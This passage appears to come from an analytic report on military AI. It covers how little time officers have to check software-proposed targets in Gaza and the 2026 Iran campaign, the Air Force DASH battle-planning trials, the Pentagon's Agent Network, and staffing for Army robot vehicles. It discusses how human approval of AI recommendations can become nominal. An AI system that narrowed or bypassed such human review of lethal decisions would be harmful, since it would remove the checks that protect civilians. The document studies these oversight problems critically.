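An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can clear 180 an hour, or 1,800 in a ten-hour shift. At ten minutes each, the same officer can clear 60 in a shift. The table also includes the shortest and longest times that the Washington Post reported.

| Time per target | Targets one officer clears in ten hours | Officers needed to clear 1,800 in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
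| 20 seconds | 1,800 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 200 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 30 |
| 5 hours | 2 | 900 |

If one target in ten is wrong, a list of 1,800 contains 180 mistakes. Suppose that a 20-second check finds 10 of them and a ten-minute review finds 120. Even if every officer has the same authority to reject a target, one officer making 20-second checks would approve 170 wrong targets, while thirty officers who divided the list and spent ten minutes on each target would approve 60 in total.

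A headquarters that wants 1,800 targets a day and assigns one officer to approve them limits how closely that officer can examine each one, without changing any rule. Over a ten-hour shift, the officer has 20 seconds per target. The officer keeps formal authority, but effective authority passes to the software and to the people who chose its training data and threshold. Automation bias, which the experiments with aircraft silhouettes measured, makes this worse, but even a thoroughly sceptical officer would have too little time to check each target properly.

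Later steps make up for a hurried approval only if someone checks them too. According to +972 Magazine, a program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. One soldier told the Washington Post that his unit estimated how full buildings were by counting phones near a cell tower, and that the software showed a green light when the estimate was 25% or lower. Errors accumulate across these steps. If the identity is right 90% of the time and the location is independently right 90% of the time, an invented figure, both are right only 81% of the time.

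### Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir built the best-known American system, the Maven Smart System. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The regional headquarters that run American operations around the world have since adopted similar software.

The most prominent use of software that proposes targets came in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that U.S. forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, said in a video released that day that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, and that AI cut some work from hours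 or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name the tools, which reportedly included Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude.

Cooper's statement settles the question of formal authority, but not how many people approved targets or how long each of them took. The strike totals do not settle this either. After the first day, U.S. forces hit between 400 and 450 targets a day, and eight officers on ten-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each. The time available for each target depends on staffing as much as on the strike rate. A 20-person team handling 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day would have 12 minutes of labour for each, from finding the target to checking the site, while 2,000 people would have 20 hours. Central Command surely used more than 20 people, and planners had probably chosen many of the first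 day's targets before the war. Even so, replacing most of a staff with software removes most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials, it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. Military Times reported that U.S. investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, but that the Pentagon had not released its findings. It is unknown whether AI helped to select the school. The building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. If the cause was an outdated entry in a target database, a reviewer with a few minutes and a recent satellite image could have caught it.

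### The September 2026 hearing

When the U.S. House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up military AI on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm, and said that AI had cut the time for decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She wanted the military to test whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure.

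Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that when AI compresses the steps from finding a target to striking it, it becomes hard for investigators to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Such reports would be more useful if the software also logged how long each approval took and how many entries each officer rejected. For example, an officer who rejects 2% of a list that is known to be 10% wrong is missing most of the errors.

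Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should concentrate on whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions later, rather than on how autonomous it is. Statistical software can give very different results after a small change in its inputs, and in complex systems it may be impossible to reconstruct why.

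The Lavender case supports Chapa's objection. By the officers' account, a person authorised every strike, so the U.S. directive on autonomous weapons would not classify Lavender as one, even though its scores largely determined the choice of targets. But Chapa's own questions also miss something, because the military had measured Lavender's error rate and accepted it. Even a system that engineers understand perfectly can propose more targets than the staff can check, a problem covered by Mysyshyn's concern with time.

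Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that commanders set the rules before the software runs. If they accept a certain level of civilian deaths, the software works within that limit. Commanders set the limit of 15 or 20 civilians in Gaza this way, and a slower review would not have changed it.

### When faster approval prevents mistakes

People without target software also attack the wrong people, even when they have plenty of information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he wants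 it only to inform the person who decides. To find a contradiction, the software would have needed another source of data, because all of Ramos's sources agreed.

Feldstein made a similar case at the hearing. AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, such as a new wall between a school and a naval base. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to bystanders, although outsiders cannot check this. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His view deserves weight, because grief and exhaustion also cause errors. But the evidence on accuracy is mixed. The Post's sources described an internal audit in which one language-processing tool did worse than a human officer would have.

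Delay also has risks. David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to suit a war with China. In a war of that scale, an enemy launcher may fire while the strike against it waits in a queue for approval.

Whether faster software reduces mistakes depends on how headquarters uses the time it saves. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on a target, eight collecting records and two judging them. If software collects the records in seconds, the officer can spend all ten minutes judging one target, or can approve five targets with the same two minutes of judgement for each. According to the officers, in the first weeks in Gaza the military approved more targets and also spent less time judging each one. CSET expects such software to make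 military planning faster with fewer people while preserving human judgement. Commanders can achieve this if they set a minimum review time before they cut staff or raise the quota.

### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** Commanders do. In Gaza they decided that rank no longer mattered and how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The engineers who chose Lavender's training data also shaped the goal, because their examples defined what a militant looked like.

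2. **Who chooses the action or target?** Formally, the officer who approves the entry. With 20 seconds for each name, the software and its threshold choose in practice. Central Command has not published the figures that would show where its own officers stand.

3. **Who carries it out?** Aircrews and missile units. In Gaza, tracking software also influenced the timing, since its alert prompted officers to mark a house for bombing.

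4. **Who can stop it?** The approving officer can reject an entry but needs a reason to, and reasons take time to find. Senior commanders have more effective power, because they can raise the threshold, lower the quota or add reviewers. One of the Israeli officers said that the strikes on junior militants ended mainly to save bombs.

5. **What happens when communication fails?** The weak link here is the flow of data about the target. Human Rights Watch pointed out that power cuts and damage to the phone network made phone locations in Gaza less reliable. A method that counts phones treats a dead battery as an empty room, so missing data makes a strike more likely, as it did with Patriot. A safer rule would treat a building with no signal as one whose occupants nobody has counted.

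## Trials of AI battle planning in the US Air Force

After a commander approves a target, staff must decide which aircraft will attack it, when, with which weapon, by what route, and with what support from tankers, jammers and reconnaissance. Armed forces call such a proposed plan a course of action. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of tests, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see whether software could write courses of action faster and better than its own crews.

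### How the sprints work

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which runs a battle laboratory for nearby Nellis Air Force Base, hosts each two-week sprint in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Programmers, most of them from private companies, build a tool and test it with air battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks during a battle. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 separate choices. Each of the 2025 sprints focused on one small part of the process.

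| Sprint | Date | What the software had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Which actions toward an object, from attack to rescue, are possible, permissible and desirable |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Which available weapon system would best destroy an identified target |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | A full course of action, with supporting forces and timing |
| MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint) | May 2026 | All three of these in sequence |
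| 2026 DASH | July 2026 | Actions against targets, and courses of action |

According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers in the first sprint worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software's error rate was about the same as the crews'. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, the source of most of the published figures.

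The order of the two runs is a weakness because crews had already had some practice when they received the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain, but it could easily hide or create a small difference in accuracy. Half the crews could have started with the software to rule this out.

### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

Choosing a weapon for a target can be slow. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that a harder task might need two weapons on two aircraft, plus an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The new tools processed each task as it arrived and returned a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons. The battle manager then chose from the list.

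The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) published the official results in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

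The extra options are of limited use because battle managers have little time to review them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and handling 20 problems in an hour leaves three minutes for each. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each option could consider six of the 300, and the software's ranking would determine which six.

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the sprints, described the results more cautiously. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports his figures of ten plans in about eight seconds for the software and three in about 16 minutes for human staff. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of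 software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks, and said a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Claude's account is compatible with the claim that software and people were equally accurate, because crews make mistakes too. But the two may make different kinds of mistake. A program that doesn't account for cloud will misjudge every infrared weapon on its list, so its top several options can all be wrong. An experienced battle manager would probably notice the cloud but might overlook a useful satellite. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a space sensor might do the job without endangering an aircrew. He also said he lacked the training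 to make full use of other services' systems. If people and software fail in different ways, each can catch some of the other's errors. It is therefore more useful to score the crew and the software together, as Ryseff recommended for bomb detectors.

### DASH 3: the 97% and the 48%

DASH 3 brought together seven software teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", meaning roughly that they could work with the fuel and forces available. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

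Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but some of the problems concerned a drifting Navy vessel or an odd electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked under time pressure, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data, after reading about 20 pages of briefing documents. The software received the same documents, and Ohlund said that it does not forget.

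The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how trained planners would handle a routine air strike. It may be a better estimate of how people would perform at difficult moments in a large war, when they would be tired, have gaps in their training and face problems they had never practised.

The 97% has more serious problems. It comes from one company's tool, and the company's programmers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. An air force could do this in peacetime for weapons it already knows, but it would have less time to do it for a report about an enemy jammer that appeared that morning. The comparison also exaggerates the gap by setting the best tool against typical human performance, instead of comparing the average tool with the average crew or the best with the best.

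DASH 3 also left out the kind of problem that the software had got wrong in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool can plan around a closed airfield without accounting for whether an infrared seeker works through cloud, so the high score does not show that programmers had fixed the earlier fault.

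First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", a good foundation to build on. She may have been describing a weaker tool than the one that scored 97%, and a viable plan can still need an experienced person to improve it. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

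Even allowing for these objections, the software was faster than the people, but the evidence that it was more accurate is limited to one well-prepared tool and to problems unfamiliar to them.

### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions from the earlier sprints. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). In each simulation, the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

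Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, or about ten minutes each. If the software still wrote its plans in under a minute, people probably spent most of the ten minutes reading, checking and choosing. This gain is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 and far below the 120-fold gap between eight seconds and 16 minutes in Claude's account of DASH 2. Commanders should expect gains nearer five- to seven-fold as long as people check the plans. Crews could go faster by checking less, as some officers approving targets in Gaza did.

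Errors can also carry over from one linked tool to the next. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13, each step was independently right 97% of the time, and nobody caught the errors, about two plans in three would be right throughout. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis of the data was still under way, so there was no accuracy figure to compare with this estimate.

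Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) reports that another DASH followed in July, in which a Space Force officer led the crew and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Changing the rules is a valuable test because a plan that was lawful when the software wrote it may be forbidden ten minutes later. Henley gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund wants later experiments to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those will be harder to score, since a judge can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel more easily than whether a risk was worth taking.

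### What is left for the person

Air Force officers promise that a person will always make the final decision, but Ohlund expects that person's role to shrink. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that a human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and sequenced, and then makes "some final decisions". The usual definition would count both as in the loop, but his distinction is useful because two officers with the same formal authority can have very different influence over the plan.

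Ohlund compares the battle manager to a staff officer who packages options for a general, and he wants computers to prepare that "menu of decisions". Generals have always chosen from options that other people prepared, so on this view software takes influence mainly from the staff. The general also loses some ability to question the plan. A staff officer who spent 19 minutes on it can explain which alternatives they dropped and which assumption worries them, but one who received it from software a minute ago may know little more than the general does.

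Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a U.S. Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, an AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. When the players discovered this half an hour into the game, one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the players judged everything afterwards by reference to it, and that this nearly made them lose the game.

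Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence is an exercise on a Chinese cyber-attack in which neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. This is weak support for so general a claim, because the students missed Taiwan too and models have become far more capable since GPT-4o. The anchoring example is also a single anecdote, as they acknowledge, but the problem may well persist with better models, since users have less reason to check a planner that makes fewer mistakes.

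They advise thinking a problem through before consulting the AI. Crews could do this with little effort by writing down the two or three conditions that any plan must meet, such as cloud cover or a tanker's endurance, before they open the AI's list. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, prefers to limit the software. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that if each use is narrow, operators will still have a good sense of what the result should look like. Linking several tools, as the Air Force did in May 2026, makes that sense harder to keep.

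### Smaller staffs

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of strategy and an Army reserve officer, argues in *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025) that a headquarters may need fewer planners if software can write plans in seconds. He says military staffs still have the structure of Napoleon's and have grown with every new field of warfare, so coordination now takes up much of their effort. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit, as Russian command posts in Ukraine have been. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, could do the routine work and leave a small team to ask "what if" questions.

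Jensen led a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that compared ways of organising such a staff. They used three scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. Jensen says the Adaptive Staff Model, in which people and agents continuously revise a plan together, outperformed the alternatives with every AI model they tried. He does not give the measure, so the size of the advantage is unclear. He adds that general-purpose models contain more information about pop culture than about war, and that untrained users let them replace critical thinking.

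A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, also favours smaller staffs but sets firmer limits. It proposes cutting the jobs that produce information, such as collecting data and assembling briefings, and keeping the people with the experience to challenge the result. One risk is that officers will trust polished plans that they did not build and cannot easily check. Another is that a staff that no longer plans by hand will be unable to do so when the network fails. An enemy could also exploit a small staff with decoys and false signals, without tampering with the software.

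Spare planners also help a headquarters keep working after an attack. Suppose a headquarters has 24 planners in one place, including four who understand fuel supply. A reform replaces them with six planners spread across three posts, and only one of the six understands fuel. The smaller headquarters is harder to find, and one missile can no longer kill the whole staff. But a hit on the fuel specialist's post would leave nobody who can tell whether the software's fuel plan makes sense. Training the other planners in fuel supply would help, though it would take time that the reform is supposed to save.

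The proposal to cut producers and keep challengers is also difficult because today's challengers learned their trade as producers. A captain who has built a hundred fuel estimates by hand recognises a bad one. If software builds them all, future captains will need to get that experience elsewhere, perhaps through exercises in which they plan without the tools and then compare results. An armed force that cuts its junior planners now will save money immediately but may not notice the loss for ten years, so it will be strongly tempted to skip this training.

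The War on the Rocks article calls for the Pentagon to try the idea at one headquarters first. A useful trial would give the same operation to a small staff with AI and a full staff, then cut each staff's network, feed it false data and remove one of its key officers.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon has put AI agents into its headquarters without waiting for such a trial. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The main contractors include Palantir, which also built Maven, and a newer company called Lumbra. The department says that the network does not select or strike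 targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The DASH tools responded to tasks people gave them. Agent Network can start earlier, because its agents search for developments that might call for a decision. The agents therefore influence which problems reach a commander, as well as the options for each, much as the mine-clearing robot limited its engineer to the mines it had found. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the department intends people to keep "supervisory roles". Supervisors would need to see a sample of what the agents discarded, because they cannot detect an omission from the options alone.

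Technical doubts about AI agents are easier to answer than doubts about managing them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each fragment of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. That limit matters less for an agent that can work through many steps or use ordinary software for calculations. But a Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices are building their own agents. The official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Without a record of an agent's performance, an officer cannot sensibly decide how far to trust it.

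### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** A commander does, by stating an intent and the limits on risk. Someone must then turn those words into data that software can use. In DASH 3 a company's programmers did this for the best tool, so contractors can end up interpreting a commander's orders.

2. **Who chooses the action or target?** The software drafts and ranks the plans, and a battle manager or commander picks one. Battle managers cannot order space or cyber operations themselves, so some plans need approval from a commander who did not take part in the planning.

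3. **Who carries it out?** Aircrews, ships and other units would do so. The sprints took place in simulation, so no crew had to fly a plan that the software had written.

4. **Who can stop it?** Whoever approves the plan can reject it, and the units can report that it will not work. A rejection is more practical when someone on the staff can still write an alternative by hand.

5. **What happens when communication fails?** A headquarters that loses its software must plan with whatever people and skills it has kept. Partial failure may be worse. If reports from one air base stop arriving, a tool may go on assigning aircraft that have already left. It should show the age of its data beside each plan and withhold any plan that depends on a report older than the commander allows.

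## The US Army's robotic combat vehicles and the number of soldiers per robot

Software that writes battle plans can serve a whole headquarters and produce a second plan in only a few more seconds. Ground robots have needed far more people. Between 2019 and 2025, the U.S. Army tried to develop Robotic Combat Vehicles (RCVs), which are armed, uncrewed scout vehicles, and in its trials each robot occupied at least two soldiers.

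### The aim

In the summer of 2023, General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told an audience of soldiers, "We should never again trade blood for first contact." First contact is the moment when a moving force meets an enemy, a minefield or an ambush, and the leading soldiers often discover the threat by being wounded. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) reports his example of a river crossing, where the Army should not learn the enemy's position from the soldiers on the assault bridge. Robots would go first, and soldiers would keep the ethical decisions, which Rainey said the Army would never hand to a robot.

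His deputy, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, was less sure whether robots would help soldiers or soldiers would help robots. Sometimes he thought a robot's purpose was to get a person into a good position. At other times he compared robots to working dogs, whose handlers take them to where they can do what only a dog can do. In the Army's trials, soldiers organised themselves around the needs of the machines, which was closer to the dog comparison.

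The Army's 2019 plan called for light, medium and heavy RCVs. The Congressional Research Service describes the light version as an expendable vehicle of no more than 10 tons with limited weapons, such as anti-tank missiles. Operators would control the robots from inside other armoured vehicles. The Army hoped that better navigation and AI might eventually let one operator control several robots. It later dropped the medium and heavy versions. Four companies received a total of about $24.7 million to build two prototypes each (John, 2023, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*).

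### Soldiers who preferred to drive

The first big trial with soldiers took place in 2020 at Fort Carson, Colorado. Brewer, Baker and colleagues analysed the results in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022). Each of the four robots had an operator, who drove it, and a gunner. Four more soldiers ran the two control vehicles, so the trial used twelve soldiers, or three per robot.

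The crews shot fairly well. Each took part in seven scored engagements, and they reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to find targets and to fire. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at only 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.5. The robots had an autonomous driving mode, but it had technical faults and a low speed limit for safety. Soldiers did many tasks by hand despite substantial training.

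This is the opposite of what happened with Patriot, whose crews trusted the computer too much. But the robots were unreliable, so a soldier who drove one by hand may have judged it correctly. The ratings don't show whether the low trust was justified, and they come from only eight people. Gunners also rated the robots' self-driving poorly, although they never used that mode. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners picked up this opinion from the operators.

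Coffman told Janes that some of the technology at the trial "knocked our socks off" and that some needed more work. He singled out a map that showed soldiers where their robots were. A second trial took place at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022. The U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* called it the Army's largest ground robotics experiment up to then.

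The Army also asked soldiers whether they had been more effective with two robots or four, after a three-week computer simulation with dozens of mock battles at Fort Benning, Georgia (DVIDS, *To help develop robotic combat vehicle*). Such answers should be checked against the soldiers' performance. In *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), 20 soldiers steered a simulated RCV around obstacles and shot at stationary targets, using eight hand controllers across the two tasks. For shooting, they preferred one controller but destroyed the targets faster with another. People who misjudge which controller suits them may also misjudge how many robots they can handle.

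### The third control vehicle

By early 2024 the Army expected to need one control vehicle for every two robots. Each control vehicle would carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs, with each pair running one robot. A platoon with four robots would therefore have two control vehicles and ten soldiers.

In July 2024 cavalry soldiers tried this arrangement with stand-ins for the future robots. It did not work well enough, and the platoon added a third control vehicle. The text of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) gives the ratio as three control vehicles for every four robots, but its subheading gives three for two. The Army's account, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024), also gives three for four, the numbers the unit used at the National Training Center in September.

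The Army did not say how many soldiers rode in each control vehicle. If each carried five, adding a third vehicle raised the platoon from 10 soldiers to 15, or from 2.5 per robot to 3.75. Four Abrams tanks need 16 soldiers, so the robots would have saved only one. Their benefit therefore depended on how far behind them the control vehicles could stay. If an enemy can find the control vehicles and hit them with drones, it has three crewed targets instead of the four it would have with the tanks.

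Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who ran the Army's Armor School, said the platoon needed the third vehicle to operate effectively and to work across different radio networks. The platoon had to share information internally and report to its company commander. Some of the extra soldiers were therefore probably there to handle communication, and better self-driving software would not reduce that work.

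An experimental infantry platoon with ground and air robots had 18 soldiers. According to the U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration*, the platoon was organised around the soldiers and equipment available, so its size does not show how many people the robots needed.

The Army abandoned the original RCV in May 2025. *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, published by the defence conference company IDGA, attributes the decision to complexity and rising costs. By August the Army had a successor, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, with a price limit of $650,000 each. A platoon that can accept losing a few of these cheaper vehicles can supervise each one less closely, but the price limit also leaves less money for the sensors and radios that looser supervision requires.

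### Driving by delayed video

Remote driving requires a minimum number of soldiers, and delay is one of the main reasons it is hard. The robot's camera compresses each picture, a radio sends it, and a computer in the control vehicle unpacks and displays it. The driver's command then has to travel back to the robot.

At 20 km/h a vehicle covers about 5.6 metres every second. If the picture on the driver's screen is half a second old, the robot has travelled about 2.8 metres since the camera took it. Suppose the picture shows a ditch and the driver needs one second to recognise it and brake. By then the robot has travelled about 8.3 metres since the picture was taken, and it continues to roll while the brake command reaches it and the brakes take hold.

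The driver can keep the first figure below one metre by staying under about 7 km/h, but this would hold up the tanks behind. Delay also upsets steering, because a driver who turns and sees no response tends to turn further, and both corrections then take effect. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan, later an author of the ten levels of automation, and William Ferrell found that people working a remote arm through a delay made a short movement, waited to see the result, and moved again. This is a sensible way to pick up an object, but a vehicle driven this way would keep stopping, which is dangerous under fire.

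The robot can avoid much of the delay if software on board brakes for obstacles while the soldier chooses the direction. This is an adaptive division of control, as in fighter aircraft whose software pulls them up before they hit the ground. It works only if the software can distinguish obstacles from harmless vegetation, which is difficult off road. Otherwise, the robot will stop for every clump of tall grass and the soldier will have to intervene repeatedly.

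Remote driving also fails when a hill, a building or a jammer blocks the signal. The RCV would have to work in cities and rough terrain, so Army engineers tested protected radio links for it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*.

### The fan-out formula

How many robots can one person direct? Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed a simple estimate in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Then:

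**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a robot can drive by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the operator can help three others for 20 seconds each before the first needs help again. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. The "+ 1" counts the robot that the operator is helping at that moment.

In rough terrain the same robot might operate alone for only 10 seconds, which lowers the fan-out to 10 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.5. Rounded down, this means the operator directs one robot and is idle for a third of the time. If a unit assigned four robots to each operator based on a test on good roads, three of them would stand still in the woods.

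The estimate of four is also too high on good roads, because it leaves no slack. Four robots at 20 seconds each fill the whole 80-second cycle, so whenever two ask for help at once, one of them waits. The operator also needs time to notice that a robot is stuck and to remember what it was doing. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues corrected the formula by adding this waiting time to the interaction time:

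**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

With an average wait of 10 seconds, the formula gives 60 ÷ (20 + 10) + 1 = 3 for the robot on good ground and about 1.3 for the one on rough ground. Waits can be much longer than this average in an ambush, when all four robots may need help at once. At 20 seconds each, the last robot would wait a minute.

The formula helps to explain the size of the Army's crews. A robot under remote control has a neglect time of about zero, so one driver can direct only one robot. Watching for targets and firing is also a continuous task, so it takes a second person. Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on the Army's requirements for such vehicles, told Lacdan that in some cases the ratio was "two Soldiers to one robot" and that the Army wanted one soldier to control many robots.

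Better autonomy raises the fan-out by lengthening neglect time, and better controls raise it by shortening interaction time. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* reports that at an August 2026 event the Army Research Laboratory showed software that lets soldiers direct teams of air and ground robots in ordinary language. If this cut the interaction time on rough ground from 20 seconds to 5, the basic fan-out would double to 3. The software may save much less time than that. If the operator spends 12 of the 20 seconds working out why the robot has stopped, giving orders faster can shorten only the other eight, and the fan-out would stay below 2.

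### One person and about 100 robots

By this arithmetic, one person could not direct 100 robots individually. At 20 seconds each, every robot would have to work alone for 33 minutes while the operator attended to the other 99. In OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that ended in 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had the person in charge give orders to groups of robots instead. The groups, made up of small aerial drones and wheeled robots, raided mock towns at Army training sites. If 25 robots can act on one order, 100 robots need only four orders.

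Several teams took part in OFFSET, each with its own system. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team, whose operator directed the swarm with a laptop and a mouse. In the last exercise, the swarm had to isolate and then raid a town where an enemy was guarding important targets. Because of errors in position and sensing, the team's ground vehicles could not move precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the opening phase.

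In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker estimated the workload of another team's swarm commander in that exercise. The algorithm they used estimates mental, visual, auditory, speech and physical workload and combines them into an overall figure. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams and her colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on realistic missions.

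That conclusion holds for the missions tested. Frequent overload may mean that people can cope with short peaks, or that the commander had no spare capacity for a surprise. The commander also belonged to the team that had built the system, and the missions involved no live enemy fire. Most important for the RCV, a swarm can carry on after losing five of 100 small robots, while a platoon that loses one of its four ten-ton vehicles loses a quarter of its force. The count of one person also excludes everyone who launches, charges and repairs the robots.

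### The Army's 2026 simulation

On 30 September 2026, the Army Research Laboratory reported on a study of a mixed air and ground formation. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulator. Their formation had a crewed control vehicle, two RCVs, a future Army aircraft and a shared supply of "launched effects", small drones released from a larger aircraft or vehicle. People controlled the opposing force. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

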